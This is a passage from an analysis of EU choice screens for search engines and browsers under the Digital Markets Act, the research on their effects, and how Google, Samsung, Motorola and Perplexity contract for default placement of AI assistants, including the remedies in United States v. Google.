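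Google updates the lists every April and October. It measures popularity by Play Store installs because it considered them accurate and available for both kinds of service. It gives the data to the Commission for review. Services write their own descriptions, subject to Google's policy.

The search choice sets the search engine in Chrome. It also determines which company's app opens and takes the query when someone taps the search box on the home screen. If the owner later deletes that app, the box can no longer open it, but Chrome keeps the chosen search engine. The app's icon goes wherever the manufacturer normally puts newly installed apps.

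Users can change their search engine later, but DuckDuckGo and Google disagree about how easy it is. DuckDuckGo's *Roadblocks to Competition* counts more than 15 steps to switch on Android, while Google counts three in Chrome. Both counts may be right, because changing the search engine in Chrome does not change it in the home screen search box. DuckDuckGo wants users to be able to change it everywhere on the phone with one click.

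In its 2026 compliance report, Google proposed a single switch in Android's default-apps menu that would also change the search box, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Gatekeepers Submit their DMA Compliance Reports* (2026). Google was also working on a way for search apps to ask users to make them the default.

### The exception for Samsung's browser

The browser screen appears only if Chrome is the default, although Google's *Your Android, your choice* (2024) describes choosing a browser as a required part of setup. Samsung phones generally come with Samsung Internet as the default, so rival browsers lose a chance to appear on them. Google estimates that practically all other Android phones default to Chrome, so the exception mainly affects Samsung. Samsung's phones still show the search screen if they have Google's search app and search box.

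If the buyer of a Samsung Galaxy phone chooses DuckDuckGo on the search choice screen, that choice does not change Samsung Internet, the browser that opens when the owner taps a link in another app. A search typed into Samsung Internet may therefore still go to Google.

At the Commission's 2025 workshop on Google's compliance, rival search engines pointed out that Google's contracts make its search engine the default in places the choice screen doesn't reach, including Samsung Internet. Google replied that Article 6(3) requires a choice only in the gatekeeper's own browser. On that reading, Google can remain the default in Samsung's browser even when the phone's owner has chosen another search engine.

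### Can an AI service join the search list?

Google's rules for the EU search screen do not exclude AI services by name. An AI service could meet the requirement to search the entire internet if it finds and summarises web pages in response to a question.

Perplexity has already qualified for the equivalent screen in Japan. Google's *Choice Screen Options* lists it beside Bing, DuckDuckGo, Google Search and Yahoo! JAPAN for the year beginning December 2026. The listing shows that Google is willing to treat an AI service as a search engine for this purpose. It doesn't establish that Perplexity appears anywhere in the EU, because Japan has its own law and Google ranks the EU's applicants country by country.

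ChatGPT might have more trouble qualifying. Google's entry rules for the EU choice screen require a search service to have its own brand and exclude one that is merely a feature of another product. Google could argue that search is only one feature of ChatGPT, which people also use for writing and coding. OpenAI could point to ChatGPT's classification as a search engine under the Digital Services Act, but that classification doesn't bind Google when it applies its own rules.

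The limit of one app per company is another obstacle. Gemini could not appear beside Google Search, and Microsoft would have to choose between Bing and Copilot. Both companies would presumably enter their established search engines, which would leave their assistants off the screen. Perplexity would not have to choose, because its search engine and assistant are the same product.

Even if Perplexity won a place, a Galaxy owner who chose it from the list would still have to change the assistant separately.

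### Chrome in the dock

Rivals have also complained about phones that do show the browser screen. Chrome often has a place in the dock, or "hotseat", the row of icons at the bottom of the Android home screen that stays visible as the user moves between pages of apps. When someone chose Firefox during setup, Firefox opened links from other apps, but Chrome kept its place in the dock.

Open Web Advocacy, which campaigns for browser competition, raised this at the 2025 workshop. Makers of rival browsers, including Mozilla, Vivaldi and Brave, supported the complaint, as did the European consumer organisation BEUC. Vivaldi said that users who had switched would find it confusing to keep seeing Chrome. Ecosia, which also makes a browser, said it had evidence that half of the people who chose an alternative never opened it.

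Apple already replaced Safari in the iPhone's dock with the browser the user chose. An Apple lawyer complained at the company's own workshop that it was the only gatekeeper required to do so.

Google argued that Article 6(3) is about defaults and that "a hotseat is not a default". Its lawyer, Clare Kelly, defined a default as the service that responds to a generic user action, such as clicking on a link. By that definition, an icon's position does not make an app a default. Kelly added that Android users can easily move their icons.

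Open Web Advocacy answered that the law covers default settings that "direct or steer" people to a gatekeeper's products, and that Chrome's position does this. It also cited Article 13(4), which forbids gatekeepers from using interface design to undermine their duties. It found a weakness in Google's definition because links in Google's own search widget open in a version of Chrome even when the user has chosen another browser.

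The campaigners' reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, since a prominent icon steers people whether or not it counts as a default app. Google has a better argument about the prompt itself, because Article 6(3) says people must be able to choose the browser the operating system directs them to "by default" but doesn't mention icons.

In March 2026 Google agreed to put the user's chosen browser in the dock of new Pixel phones, while maintaining that the law did not require this, as reported in Open Web Advocacy's *Google backs down, will grant hotseat in EU browser choice screen*. The group called the change a significant win, but it does not cover phones from other manufacturers, and whether the law requires it remains unsettled.

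Even Google's narrow definition seems to cover the assistant that opens when someone holds down a phone's power button, because holding the button is a generic action in Kelly's sense.

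## Did choice screens change what people use?

Choice screens have changed what some people use, more for browsers than for search engines. Since the DMA screens appeared in March 2024, Firefox has gained many users on European iPhones and proportionally fewer on Android phones. Google's share of mobile search in the EU has barely changed.

Randomized experiments give the clearest evidence of whether choice screens change what people use. Studies of real choice screens have to compare countries that have them with countries that don't, and those countries may differ in other ways. Companies' announcements of their own growth usually include no comparison.

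### Paying people to try Bing

The best evidence on search comes from the United States. In spring 2024, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited computer users from an online survey panel and had them install a browser extension that logged their searches (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2026). Of the 1,461 people who completed the study, 96% used Google and the rest used Microsoft's Bing.

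The researchers assigned the Google users at random to four groups:

| Group | What the researchers asked people to do | Bing's share during the paid period | Bing's share near the end of the two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Read about browser bookmarks | No payment | About 1% |
| Active choice | Choose a default search engine | No payment | 2.5% |
| Two-week trial | Use Bing for 14 days for $1, $10 or $25, then choose a default | 60% | 22% |
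| Default change | Use Bing for two days for $10, with no reminder afterwards | 73% | About 40% |

The active choice group had the experience closest to a choice screen. The researchers asked these people which search engine they wanted and guided them through the setting, so nobody could overlook the question or fail to find the setting, and almost everyone chose Google.

The two-week trial had a much larger effect. A payment of $1 raised Bing's share to 31%, and $25 raised it to 74%. Many people therefore preferred Google only mildly, while some preferred it strongly. Of those who switched for $10, a third kept Bing when the payments stopped and they had to choose again. Among those who kept Bing and answered a later survey, 66% said it was better than they had expected.

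The researchers paid people in the default change group to use Bing for only two days, but more of them were still using it at the end. They had not been asked to choose again. In a survey of those who stayed with Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep it.

Allcott and colleagues' model shows why a choice screen does so little here. In simplified notation, a rival's share among people whose browser comes with another default is:

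share = (1 − *φ*) × *S*(*Δ* − *σ*(1 − *δ*))

A fraction *φ* of people never pay attention to the setting. For everyone else, *Δ* is how good they think the rival is compared with the default, *σ* is the one-off switching cost, and *δ* is the weight they give the future. Because tastes differ, *S* converts the result into the share of attentive people who pick the rival.

A choice screen gets everyone's attention and removes the cost of switching, but it doesn't change what people believe about the quality of each search engine. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of people never pay attention and that switching costs are negligible. A screen in Chrome would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points, because most inattentive Chrome users think Google is better. If everyone also had accurate beliefs about both search engines, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24%.

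Changing the default has a larger effect than showing a choice screen, but it makes some people worse off. In the model, making Bing the default in every browser raises its share by 39 percentage points and costs users the equivalent of $73 each per year, since many get a search engine they like less. Starting everyone on Bing and showing a choice screen after they have used it lowers Google's share by 15 percentage points, with almost no overall loss to users.

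A choice screen can also help the market leader. Among people who began the experiment with Bing, an active choice raised Google's share from 3.8% to 18%. That group had only 32 people, so the figure is rough. But an increase is plausible, because Bing is the default in Microsoft's Edge browser and some people presumably use it only because they have never changed the setting.

The experiment covered computers, not phones. The researchers note that switching may be harder on a phone, in which case a choice screen would remove a bigger obstacle there. Their participants were also younger and more educated than the average American adult, and may have been unusually willing to change their habits for a few dollars.

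### Choosing a browser on a simulated phone

In *Can browser choice screens be effective?* (2023), Akesson, Luca and colleagues asked 12,000 people in Germany, Spain and Poland to set up a realistic on-screen simulation of a Samsung phone or a Windows computer and then use its browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, commissioned the study and employs two of its authors.

In a control group that got the preset browser without a choice, just over half expected to change it. Among people who used a choice screen, 98% expected to keep the browser they chose. They were 13% less likely than the control group to expect to use a browser from Samsung, Google or Microsoft, although around seven in ten still picked one of those browsers.

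Several details of the screen affected which browsers people chose. When people had to tap to see a description of each browser, 73% chose one from those three companies. When the screen showed descriptions, star ratings and an explanation of what a browser is, 70% did. Chrome lost 7 percentage points when it appeared fourth in the list instead of first. The preset browsers lost 6 points, more than a third of their share.

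The preset browser also did better when the screen appeared later. During setup, 11% of people chose it, compared with 19% when the screen appeared only after they had tapped its icon, perhaps because they wanted to get on with browsing. Google shows the screen during setup, which probably helps rivals.

Vasquez Duque (2025) objects in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* that people in a paid study examine a choice screen more closely than people setting up a new phone. This is a good reason to distrust the total number who chose independent browsers, but it matters less for the comparisons between designs because every group was in the same artificial situation.

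### Countries with and without choice screens

Vasquez Duque also measured the effects of real choice screens by comparing a product's actual market share in Europe with an estimate of what it would have been without the screen. The estimate is based on trends in other high-income countries.

Microsoft's browser ballot reduced Internet Explorer's share by an estimated 2.1 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.6 to 3.6. The estimate covers only the ballot's first year, before the technical error hid the ballot from many users. Internet Explorer was losing users to Firefox and Chrome almost everywhere, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed much of that decline to the ballot.

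The same method gives small effects for the DMA screens, using data up to early 2025. Google's share of mobile search fell by 0.56 percentage points and Chrome's share of browsing by 1.8 points. Firefox and Opera each gained less than half a point. KGI relied on this analysis in its comment to the CMA.

However, the Chrome figure is hard to interpret because it appears to include iPhones, where Chrome is one of the alternatives to Safari. Apple's choice screen could therefore bring Chrome new users and hide part of its losses on Android. The timing is also odd, since the effects were strongest in June 2024, three months after the screens began, and Chrome's losses seemed to be shrinking by early 2025.

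In *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025) estimate that Google's 2020 choice screen in Europe lowered its search share by less than 1 percentage point. They compare it with measures in Russia and Turkey, where Google lost more than 10 points.

Russia's 2017 choice screen appears to have succeeded, but it differed from the European one in important ways. It reached all Android users, including those who already had a phone, and offered only Google and two Russian search engines, Yandex and Mail.ru. Google also had to end its exclusive agreements with manufacturers and let them preinstall rivals. Yandex was well known and had a strong product, and Vasquez Duque notes that its status as a national champion may have helped.

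Turkey's competition authority made Google change its contracts so that manufacturers could choose another default search engine. Huawei, which sold many phones there, switched to Yandex. Because Turkey didn't use a choice screen, the case is evidence for the power of defaults and of the companies that set them, not for choice screens.

An earlier draft, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023), simulated two changes to the European screen. Showing it on every Android phone would have lowered Google's share by about 3 percentage points, and so would guaranteeing a place for Google's strongest rival in each country. The published study revised the draft's main estimates, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that the auctions and the restriction to new phones both weakened the screen, but that fixing either would still have left Google far ahead.

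### Firefox on iPhones and Android phones

The strongest evidence in favour of the DMA screens comes from browsers. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) uses Mozilla's daily counts of active Firefox copies to compare the 27 EU countries with 43 others from 2022 to 2025.

The choice screens raised Firefox use by an average of about 60% on iPhones and iPads and 6% on Android over the whole period after March 2024. The effect grew with time, and from 15 months after the start, Firefox use was 113% higher on Apple's devices and 12% higher on Android than it would have been without the screens.

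Apple showed its choice screen to existing users when they opened Safari, and later showed a stricter version to people who still had Safari as the default. It also put the chosen browser in the dock. Android's screen appeared mainly on new phones that came with Chrome as the default. Because these differences occurred together, the study can't show how much each one mattered.

Akesson and colleagues roughly estimate how much the screen's limited reach may have mattered on Android. In a survey, 36% of smartphone users planned to buy a new phone within a year, and Samsung accounts for about 51% of Android use in the EU. If the screen appeared on every new Android phone, a 12% overall rise implies a 33% rise among people who saw it (12 ÷ 0.36). If it appeared on no Samsung phones, the implied rise is 68%.

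This calculation probably overstates the effect. The 12% figure covers the second half of 2025, when people had been buying phones with the screen for about 18 months. Allowing for 18 months of purchases at the same rate would reduce the range to roughly 22% to 45%. Google also sent the screens to some older phones through updates, which would reduce it further.

The gap between the platforms also looks smaller in numbers of users. Firefox's gain on Apple's devices is nine times its gain on Android in percentage terms, but only roughly twice as large in users. Over the four years, Firefox averaged about 3.9 million daily users on Android in the EU and 870,000 on Apple's devices. A 12% rise from the Android average is about 470,000 users, and a 113% rise from the Apple average is just under a million.

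Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* presents the study as the work of independent researchers, but two of the seven authors work for Mozilla, which also funded an earlier project by four of the others. The comparison with other countries is still much better evidence than a growth figure alone. But the study covers only Firefox, so it can't show whether the new users came from Chrome, Safari or another small browser.

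### The growth figures the Commission cites

In its review of the DMA, the European Commission uses simpler figures to argue that the choice screens are helping smaller companies. Its staff document reports that new users of the browser Aloha rose 250% and that Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France.

Both figures come from the companies. Aloha's appeared in a news article in April 2024, only a month after the screens began. Mozilla published its Firefox figures a year into the scheme, without absolute numbers. According to heise online's *Forced browser selection*, the number of Firefox users had almost doubled in Germany and grown by 111% in France.

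Without those numbers, a large percentage can describe a small change. If a browser usually gains 2,000 new users a week and then gains 7,000, that is a 250% increase in new users. The extra 5,000 people would be a tiny share of a market of hundreds of millions of phones, and some of them might soon go back to their old browser. The Firefox figures also concern iPhones, so they don't measure whether people are leaving Chrome on Android.

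The effect looks smaller in market shares. Google still had more than 95% of mobile search in the EU in early 2025, according to the StatCounter data that Vasquez Duque used. StatCounter measures page views, so someone who downloads a new browser and rarely opens it has little effect on its figures.

In 2026 Mozilla said that people had chosen Firefox on DMA screens more than six million times. That is the number of choices, not current users, and it may include people who already used Firefox and chose it again on a new phone. Mozilla also says that retention is five times higher when people choose Firefox on a choice screen, but it doesn't give the underlying rates.

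The European Commission acknowledges that the impact of Article 6(3) is "not yet fully observable" and that AI chatbots with a search function complicate the assessment. Someone who switches from Google to ChatGPT has changed how they search, even if Google's share among traditional search engines stays the same.

Howell (2026), in *The EU’s Marking of Its Own Digital Markets Act Homework Found Wanting*, criticises the Commission for relying on what interested parties told it and neglecting quantitative research. That criticism is fair for the Commission's evidence on choice screens. But Howell goes too far in claiming that the staff document includes no responses from gatekeepers, because the document reports their objections to the interoperability rules.

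### How slowly a screen on new phones changes market share

A choice screen can have a sizeable effect on the people who see it but change overall market share only slightly for years.

Suppose a country has 100 million Android phones, and Google is the search engine on 95% of them. Owners replace 25 million phones a year, starting with the oldest. With a choice screen, 10% of buyers choose a rival and keep it, compared with the 5% who would use one otherwise.

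| | New phones that have shown a screen, if all do | Google's share if every new phone shows a screen | Google's share if half of new phones show one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| End of year 1 | 25 million | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| End of year 2 | 50 million | 92.5% | 93.8% |
| End of year 3 | 75 million | 91.3% | 93.1% |
| End of year 4 | 100 million | 90% | 92.5% |

At the end of the first year, Google's share is 90% on 25 million phones and still 95% on the other 75 million, so its overall share is 93.75%. The screen has doubled the number of buyers who choose a rival, but Google has lost only 1.25 percentage points overall.

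A study of the first year would find an even smaller effect: an average loss for Google of about 0.6 points, if people buy phones at a steady rate. This is close to Vasquez Duque's estimate for the DMA. The numbers here are invented, so they can't be used to infer the real effect on each buyer, but the example shows that a study can find an effect of about half a point even when the screen changes the choice of one buyer in 20.

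Showing the screen on every phone, including those already in use, would immediately bring Google's share down to 90%, assuming existing owners responded as buyers did. The effect would be smaller if some people went back to Google. With a screen on every new phone, Google's share after four years would be 92% if two in five of the people who chose a rival because of the screen switched back.

The slow replacement of phones can therefore explain why an effect takes time to appear, but not the result in the American experiment, where everyone in the active choice group was asked to choose at once and almost all of them chose Google.

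### Do people prefer Google, or are the screens and rivals weak?

Radic (2026) argues in *If at First Consumers Don't Switch, Regulate Again* that supporters of the DMA accept people's choices only when they leave a gatekeeper, taking switching as evidence that the law works and staying as evidence that it needs to go further. This is a serious objection because, if so, no result could count against choice screens. Answering it requires working out what each explanation for the small effects would predict.

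If people simply prefer Google, they should choose it even on a clear screen that everyone sees, and a choice screen should help Google wherever another search engine is the default. The American experiment fits both predictions. In January 2024, Google removed clickable maps and direct links to Google Maps from its search results for EU users. Pape and Rossi (2026), in *Is Competition Only One Click Away?*, found that searches for maps and Google Maps then rose by more than 21%, which also suggests that many people wanted Google's service enough to look for it.

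Preference explains much of Google's share of search, but some of that preference comes from not having tried anything else. A third of the people who took $10 to try Bing kept using it when they could have gone back to Google. On a choice screen, people have to judge the alternatives before they have tried them.

If poor design is to blame, changing the screen should change the result. For browsers, there is good evidence that it does, including the effects of list order and timing in the simulation. Firefox's larger gains on iPhones are also consistent with this, although iPhones and Android phones differ in other ways. Design seems to matter less for search, since clear instructions and personal guidance persuaded hardly anyone to leave Google. Better design might still help people discover a search engine they don't know. The American experiment didn't test this because it offered only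 Google and Bing.

The third explanation is that rivals are weaker because they have fewer users. Search engines are improved using data on what people search for and click on, so a small one may have trouble getting better. *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* uses a theoretical model to show that defaults can then matter a lot even when switching is easy. If this is the main problem, people who try a rival should find it worse, and sharing Google's data should help rivals catch up. Choice screens should also work best where a rival is already strong, as Yandex was in Russia.

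*The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* adds that choice screens may make this problem worse. They benefit users in the short run but can deprive the weaker company of the users it needs to improve. A rival that wins the default position gets all the people who never change it, but if those people are shown a choice screen, most of them may pick the leader.

Allcott and colleagues found only limited support for the idea that a lack of data is what holds rivals back. Using Bing's search logs, they estimated that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches that lead to a click from 23.5% to 24.8%. They also made Bing worse for some participants by reversing the order of its results. Those participants noticed and rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only about 3 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers call their analysis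 of data sharing speculative, and it leaves out other advantages of size, such as spreading the cost of indexing the web over more users.

Each explanation can account for the result in Russia, so that case doesn't show which one is right. Many Russians liked Yandex, the screen reached every Android user, and Yandex was already large enough to compete with Google.

A planned experiment on iPhones could separate the explanations more clearly. In *Competition by Design*, Kandula, Cohney and Mayer (2026) say they will show some people a list of search engines that includes Google, others a list with Google at the bottom, and others a list without it. A fourth group will have DuckDuckGo set as their default. The researchers will check whether people keep the new search engine and whether their opinion of it improves with use. If their opinion improves, the researchers argue, giving rivals more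 of Google's data is unlikely to change much, because the rivals' main problem is that people haven't tried them.

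## How does an assistant get first place on a phone, and what is that place worth?

An assistant usually gets first place on a phone through a contract with the manufacturer. Google, for example, pays Samsung to give Gemini that place on Galaxy phones. First place is probably worth less for assistants than it has been for search engines, since ChatGPT became the most used assistant without it.

Most of the public information about these contracts comes from *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Executives from Google, Samsung, Motorola and Perplexity then gave evidence about their AI deals. Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* of 2 September 2025 describes the deals, but most of the dollar amounts are blacked out.

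### How Google secured first place for search

Google has used two kinds of contract with Android manufacturers, one of which is the licence for its apps. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Scott Morton (2026) explains that the licence at issue in the American case required manufacturers to preinstall Google Search and put it on the home screen. In Europe, Google has licensed Search and Chrome separately from its other apps since the Commission's 2018 decision.

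The other is a revenue-sharing agreement, which gives a manufacturer or mobile carrier part of what Google earns from searches on its phones. Google used to offer a larger share on phones that had no rival search engine preinstalled, and it paid that share on nearly all the phones these agreements covered. In 2021 Google paid its partners, including Apple, more than $26 billion.

These agreements also made manufacturers cautious about rival assistants. Motorola wanted to work with other AI companies but wasn't sure its agreement allowed this. On 17 April 2025, days before the hearing on remedies, Google told Motorola and the carriers AT&T and Verizon in writing that they could carry other companies' assistants. It also stopped requiring Motorola to include Google Assistant, the voice assistant that Gemini is replacing.

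Two days later Google signed a new revenue-sharing agreement with Samsung for the US. Samsung can now decide, for each phone and each place where people start a search, whether to use Google and collect the payment. It can also work with other search engines and assistants. Samsung's US licence for Google's apps had already lapsed, so it no longer had to put Google's search box or Chrome on phones sold there.

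### What Google pays Samsung for

Gemini has a contract of its own. The Gemini Commercial Agreement between Google and Samsung began on 1 January 2025, applies worldwide and runs to the end of 2027, with an automatic extra year. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Samsung earns money only on devices that meet Google's conditions. On a new device, Samsung has to:

- preinstall the Gemini app in the app tray, the screen that lists all apps, either in alphabetical order or next to the Play Store
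- make a long press of the Side button open Gemini by default
- make a spoken "Hey Google" or "Hey Gemini" open it by default
- let Google choose other ways of offering Gemini during setup
- install Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the phone itself, if the hardware is good enough, along with AICore, the Android software that runs it.

The contract doesn't require a Gemini icon on the home screen or in the dock, and Samsung may offer those places to other companies. Google evidently most wanted the button and the wake word, which open an assistant without the owner looking for an app. The condition about setup may also explain why new Galaxy phones introduce Gemini during that process.

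The last condition could give Google a more lasting advantage. AICore supports only Google's own model. A rival can put its model on the phone too, as Samsung does with Gauss, but other companies would need to work with the manufacturer and the chip maker. An expert witness for the government thought manufacturers might not want to add a second system alongside AICore.

Google makes three kinds of payment:

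| Payment | What Samsung receives | What the amount depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A monthly sum, up to a maximum | Whether use of Gemini on the devices reaches certain targets |
| Bounty | A sum for each device activated | The country, and whether the device is new or already in use |
| Revenue share | A percentage of Gemini's advertising and subscription revenue on the devices | How much Gemini earns there |

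Google executive Peter Fitzgerald confirmed in court that Google made monthly payments to Samsung for installing the Gemini app. Nylen's *Google paid Samsung 'enormous sums' for Gemini AI app installs* describes the payments as an "enormous sum of money". Without the figures, they can't be compared with what Google pays for search.

The usage targets suggest that Google doesn't expect placement alone to get people to use Gemini. They also give Samsung a reason to keep promoting Gemini after selling the phone. For example, Samsung's settings menu recommends Google's assistant as the one "optimized for Galaxy". Whether or not the contract covers that label, Samsung benefits if the label persuades people to stay with Gemini.

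Google was probably paying mostly for future revenue, or to stop a rival from becoming the assistant that Samsung owners were used to. It could not have been paying for immediate advertising income, the way it does with search, because Gemini showed no advertisements when Fitzgerald testified in April 2025. The executive in charge of the Gemini app said it sent hardly any traffic to Google Search either. Google did earn some money from subscriptions.

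The agreement allows Samsung to carry other assistants and to leave the contract each year. Samsung could give a rival its own wake word or an additional button. But a long press of the Side button can open only one assistant, and Samsung has to make that assistant Gemini by default to collect Google's money.

### Perplexity's deals with Motorola and Samsung

Motorola has accepted money from Google while working with Google's rivals. In June 2024 it signed two agreements with Google. Under the first, Google paid for advertising for its services on Motorola's Razr and Edge phones until the end of the year, and Motorola could not spend that money promoting anyone else's assistant. Under the second, Gemini was put on the home screen of four models, and Google paid Motorola for each subscription. Google then provided another fund for marketing Gemini during 2025.

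Perplexity got less from Motorola, which agreed to preinstall the Perplexity app on new phones but without a place on the home screen or a wake word. However, a Google executive testified that Motorola's own assistant, Moto AI, would include Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot and open from a dedicated button. Users could therefore reach Perplexity quickly, but only through Moto AI.

Dmitry Shevelenko, an executive at Perplexity, told the court that manufacturers would have "true freedom" if they could choose the best AI product without fearing that Google would pay them less. Perplexity has an interest in saying so, but Motorola's uncertainty about its own contract supports the point. Quality matters too. In T3's *One of Samsung Galaxy S26's new features requires a new wake word*, a reviewer found Motorola's mix of assistants "a bit disjointed" and thought Gemini was usually the better option.

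Samsung gave Perplexity a stronger position on the Galaxy S26, including a wake phrase and connections to Samsung's own apps. Android Authority reports that Perplexity also helped Samsung rebuild Bixby, so people may use Perplexity's technology without choosing Perplexity. Neither company appears to have disclosed whether Perplexity pays for any of this.

### Which assistant opens from where

The Galaxy S26 offers three assistants, but they don't start from the same position:

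| | Gemini | Bixby | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Google | Samsung | Perplexity |
| Long press of the Side button | Opens by default | Only if the owner selects it | Only if the owner selects it |
| Wake phrase | "Hey Google" | "Hey Bixby" | "Hey, Perplexity", once the owner has set it up |
| Getting started | Comes with the phone | Comes with the phone | The owner downloads the app and logs in |

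The Shortcut's *Galaxy S26 will get Perplexity as Samsung expands AI features* describes the three wake phrases as a way for Samsung to suit different users' needs. An owner can call any of the three assistants by name once it is set up, but the button opens Gemini unless the owner changes it.

Gemini also benefits from habits that people formed with an older product. Google has been replacing Google Assistant on phones with Gemini, its generative AI assistant. The Galaxy S25, released in early 2025, was Samsung's first series with Gemini as the standard assistant, according to heise online's *For Gemini as a standard app*. People who had spent years saying "Hey Google" to set a timer could keep saying it and reach Gemini without having chosen to switch.

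At the trial, a Google executive said that manufacturers can have another company's search service respond to Circle to Search. Samsung therefore appears able to choose which service its phones use for this feature, but the CMA found that users couldn't change it.

The settings page also favours Gemini, which Samsung labels "optimized". Android Authority explains that manufacturers couldn't have added such recommendations without Google, because Google controls that part of Android. Google has said it doesn't plan to use the feature on its Pixel phones.

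The label, meant for assistants that work with a manufacturer's own apps, can be accurate and still unfair to rivals. Some manufacturers have connected Gemini to their calendar and notes apps through an Android feature called App Functions, but Scott Morton writes that only Gemini had access to this feature when the Commission examined it in April 2026. Other assistants couldn't use it to qualify for the label, however good they were. A manufacturer can build its own connections to a rival assistant instead, as Samsung did with Perplexity, but the rival then depends on the manufacturer's help.

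### What the American court banned

Mehta included AI products in the remedy because he saw them as the main threat to Google's search monopoly and didn't want Google to use the same contracts against them. The final judgment, which he issued on 5 December 2025, covers devices sold in the US and lasts six years. Under it, Google may not:

- refuse a manufacturer the Play Store or any other Google app because it won't carry Gemini
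- make payment for one Google product depend on the placement of another
- pay for placement under a contract that lasts more than a year
- make payments or app licences depend on a manufacturer keeping rival AI products off its phones.

The last ban in the judgment from the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) covers carriers as well as manufacturers. It also protects their right to develop, sell and display a rival product, so Samsung can build its own.

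Google had asked for looser rules for Gemini than for Search. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 5 December explains that these would have let Google, for example, refuse to license Google Maps to a manufacturer that did not also distribute Gemini. Google argued that it had no market power in AI assistants and that Microsoft attached similar conditions to Copilot. Judge Mehta had seen no evidence that Microsoft did this. In any case, he wrote, the rules were meant to let others compete, and Google did not need the same freedom as its competitors.

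Google also wanted to keep multiyear contracts that manufacturers could leave each year. Mehta required the contracts to end after a year, because manufacturers had tended to renew without seriously considering anyone else. Rivals also know when to make an offer if the end date is fixed.

The Samsung agreement doesn't seem to fit these rules. It runs for three years, and Google pays only if Samsung gives Gemini both the button and the wake word. Google cited the agreement to argue for treating Gemini more leniently, but Mehta replied that he had only described the agreement, not approved its terms. The companies would presumably have had to change it for phones sold in the US.

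The new rules give Samsung more room to bargain. Mehta defined a device so narrowly that two Galaxy S25s count as two devices. Samsung could sell some phones with Gemini behind the Side button and others with Perplexity, and Google could not withhold payment for the first group because of the second. Samsung may not want the extra complication, however.

None of this applies to phones sold in Europe, and the Commission's July 2026 order still lets manufacturers sell defaults there. So neither decision stops Google from buying both the button and the wake word on a Galaxy phone sold in Berlin.

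### What Google may still buy

Google can still pay to be the default. The government had asked for a ban on nearly all payments for search placement. Mehta accepted that a ban might open up the market, but rejected it because it would probably harm the companies that receive the money and their customers. A Samsung executive testified that without Google's payments the company might have to raise prices or remove features from phones. American carriers use the money to subsidise phones.

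Mehta also expected that, if Google couldn't pay manufacturers, many would keep its search engine anyway because it was the best, so Google would save billions of dollars and lose little. This argument is weaker for assistants. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google's models had no distinct advantage over rivals' in accuracy or on other technical measures, so a manufacturer that stopped receiving money for Gemini would have less reason to keep it.

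The judge was more willing to allow payments because AI companies had raised so much money. OpenAI alone had recently raised $40 billion. This gave him hope that, if better products came along, Google would not win every placement just by paying the most. He recognised that Google could still afford to pay more and said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover. He also mentioned a compromise under which Google could pay for distribution but not for the default position, but no one had proposed it and he had too little evidence to adopt it. Applied to assistants, this compromise would let Google pay Samsung to include Gemini but not to put it behind the Side button.

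Rival assistants may also get help improving their answers, because Google must share some search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results. Mehta rewrote the definition of a competitor so that companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity could apply. OpenAI had earlier asked Google for access to its search results, and Google refused.

### Why the judge rejected choice screens

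The government also asked for yearly choice screens for search engines on Google's Pixel phones and in Chrome. Mehta agreed that defaults are powerful and that a choice screen could, in theory, weaken them, but he refused the request for three reasons.

He thought courts should not design products. He also pointed out that the case concerned Google's contracts with other companies, and that nobody had shown it was illegal for Google to use its own search engine in its own products. Neither reason matters much in the EU, where legislators have already decided that some gatekeepers must show choice screens.

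His third reason was that the screens would not work. He cited their small effect in Europe and the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, and concluded that people have no genuine choice until a rival can match Google's quality. Apple's Eddy Cue made the same point at the hearing, saying that Apple would show a choice screen but that it wouldn't matter until one of the options offered something new and valuable.

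For assistants, that condition may already have been met by the time of the ruling. Mehta found that competition in AI was intense, with companies repeatedly overtaking one another. His opinion is good evidence that a search choice screen would do little, but it doesn't show that a choice screen for assistants would fail for the same reason.

### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to overturn the decision that lets Google keep sharing search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports that in October a group of states argued that without a ban on paying to be the default, Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with what it had gained illegally.

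Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding itself, arguing that it competed on merit (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). If Google wins completely, the limits on its Gemini contracts would lose their legal basis. If the government wins its ban, the effect on Gemini would depend on whether the ban covers more than search.

The DOJ and Google jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the search appeal as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing before Judge Mehta about how to carry out the remedies. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that the government is demanding more than he ordered.

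### Installs, users and requests

Separating three measures that companies often use interchangeably helps show what first place is worth. Installs count the phones that have an app. Monthly users are the people who open it at least once in a month. The number of requests shows how much they rely on it.

Preinstallation raises the first number automatically, and a button can raise the second even if people press it by accident or out of curiosity. Take an invented example of 100 phones that come with Gemini:

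| | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Phones with the app | 100 | 40 |
| People who use it in a month | 50 | 35 |
| Requests per user | 4 | 60 |
| Total requests | 200 | 2,100 |

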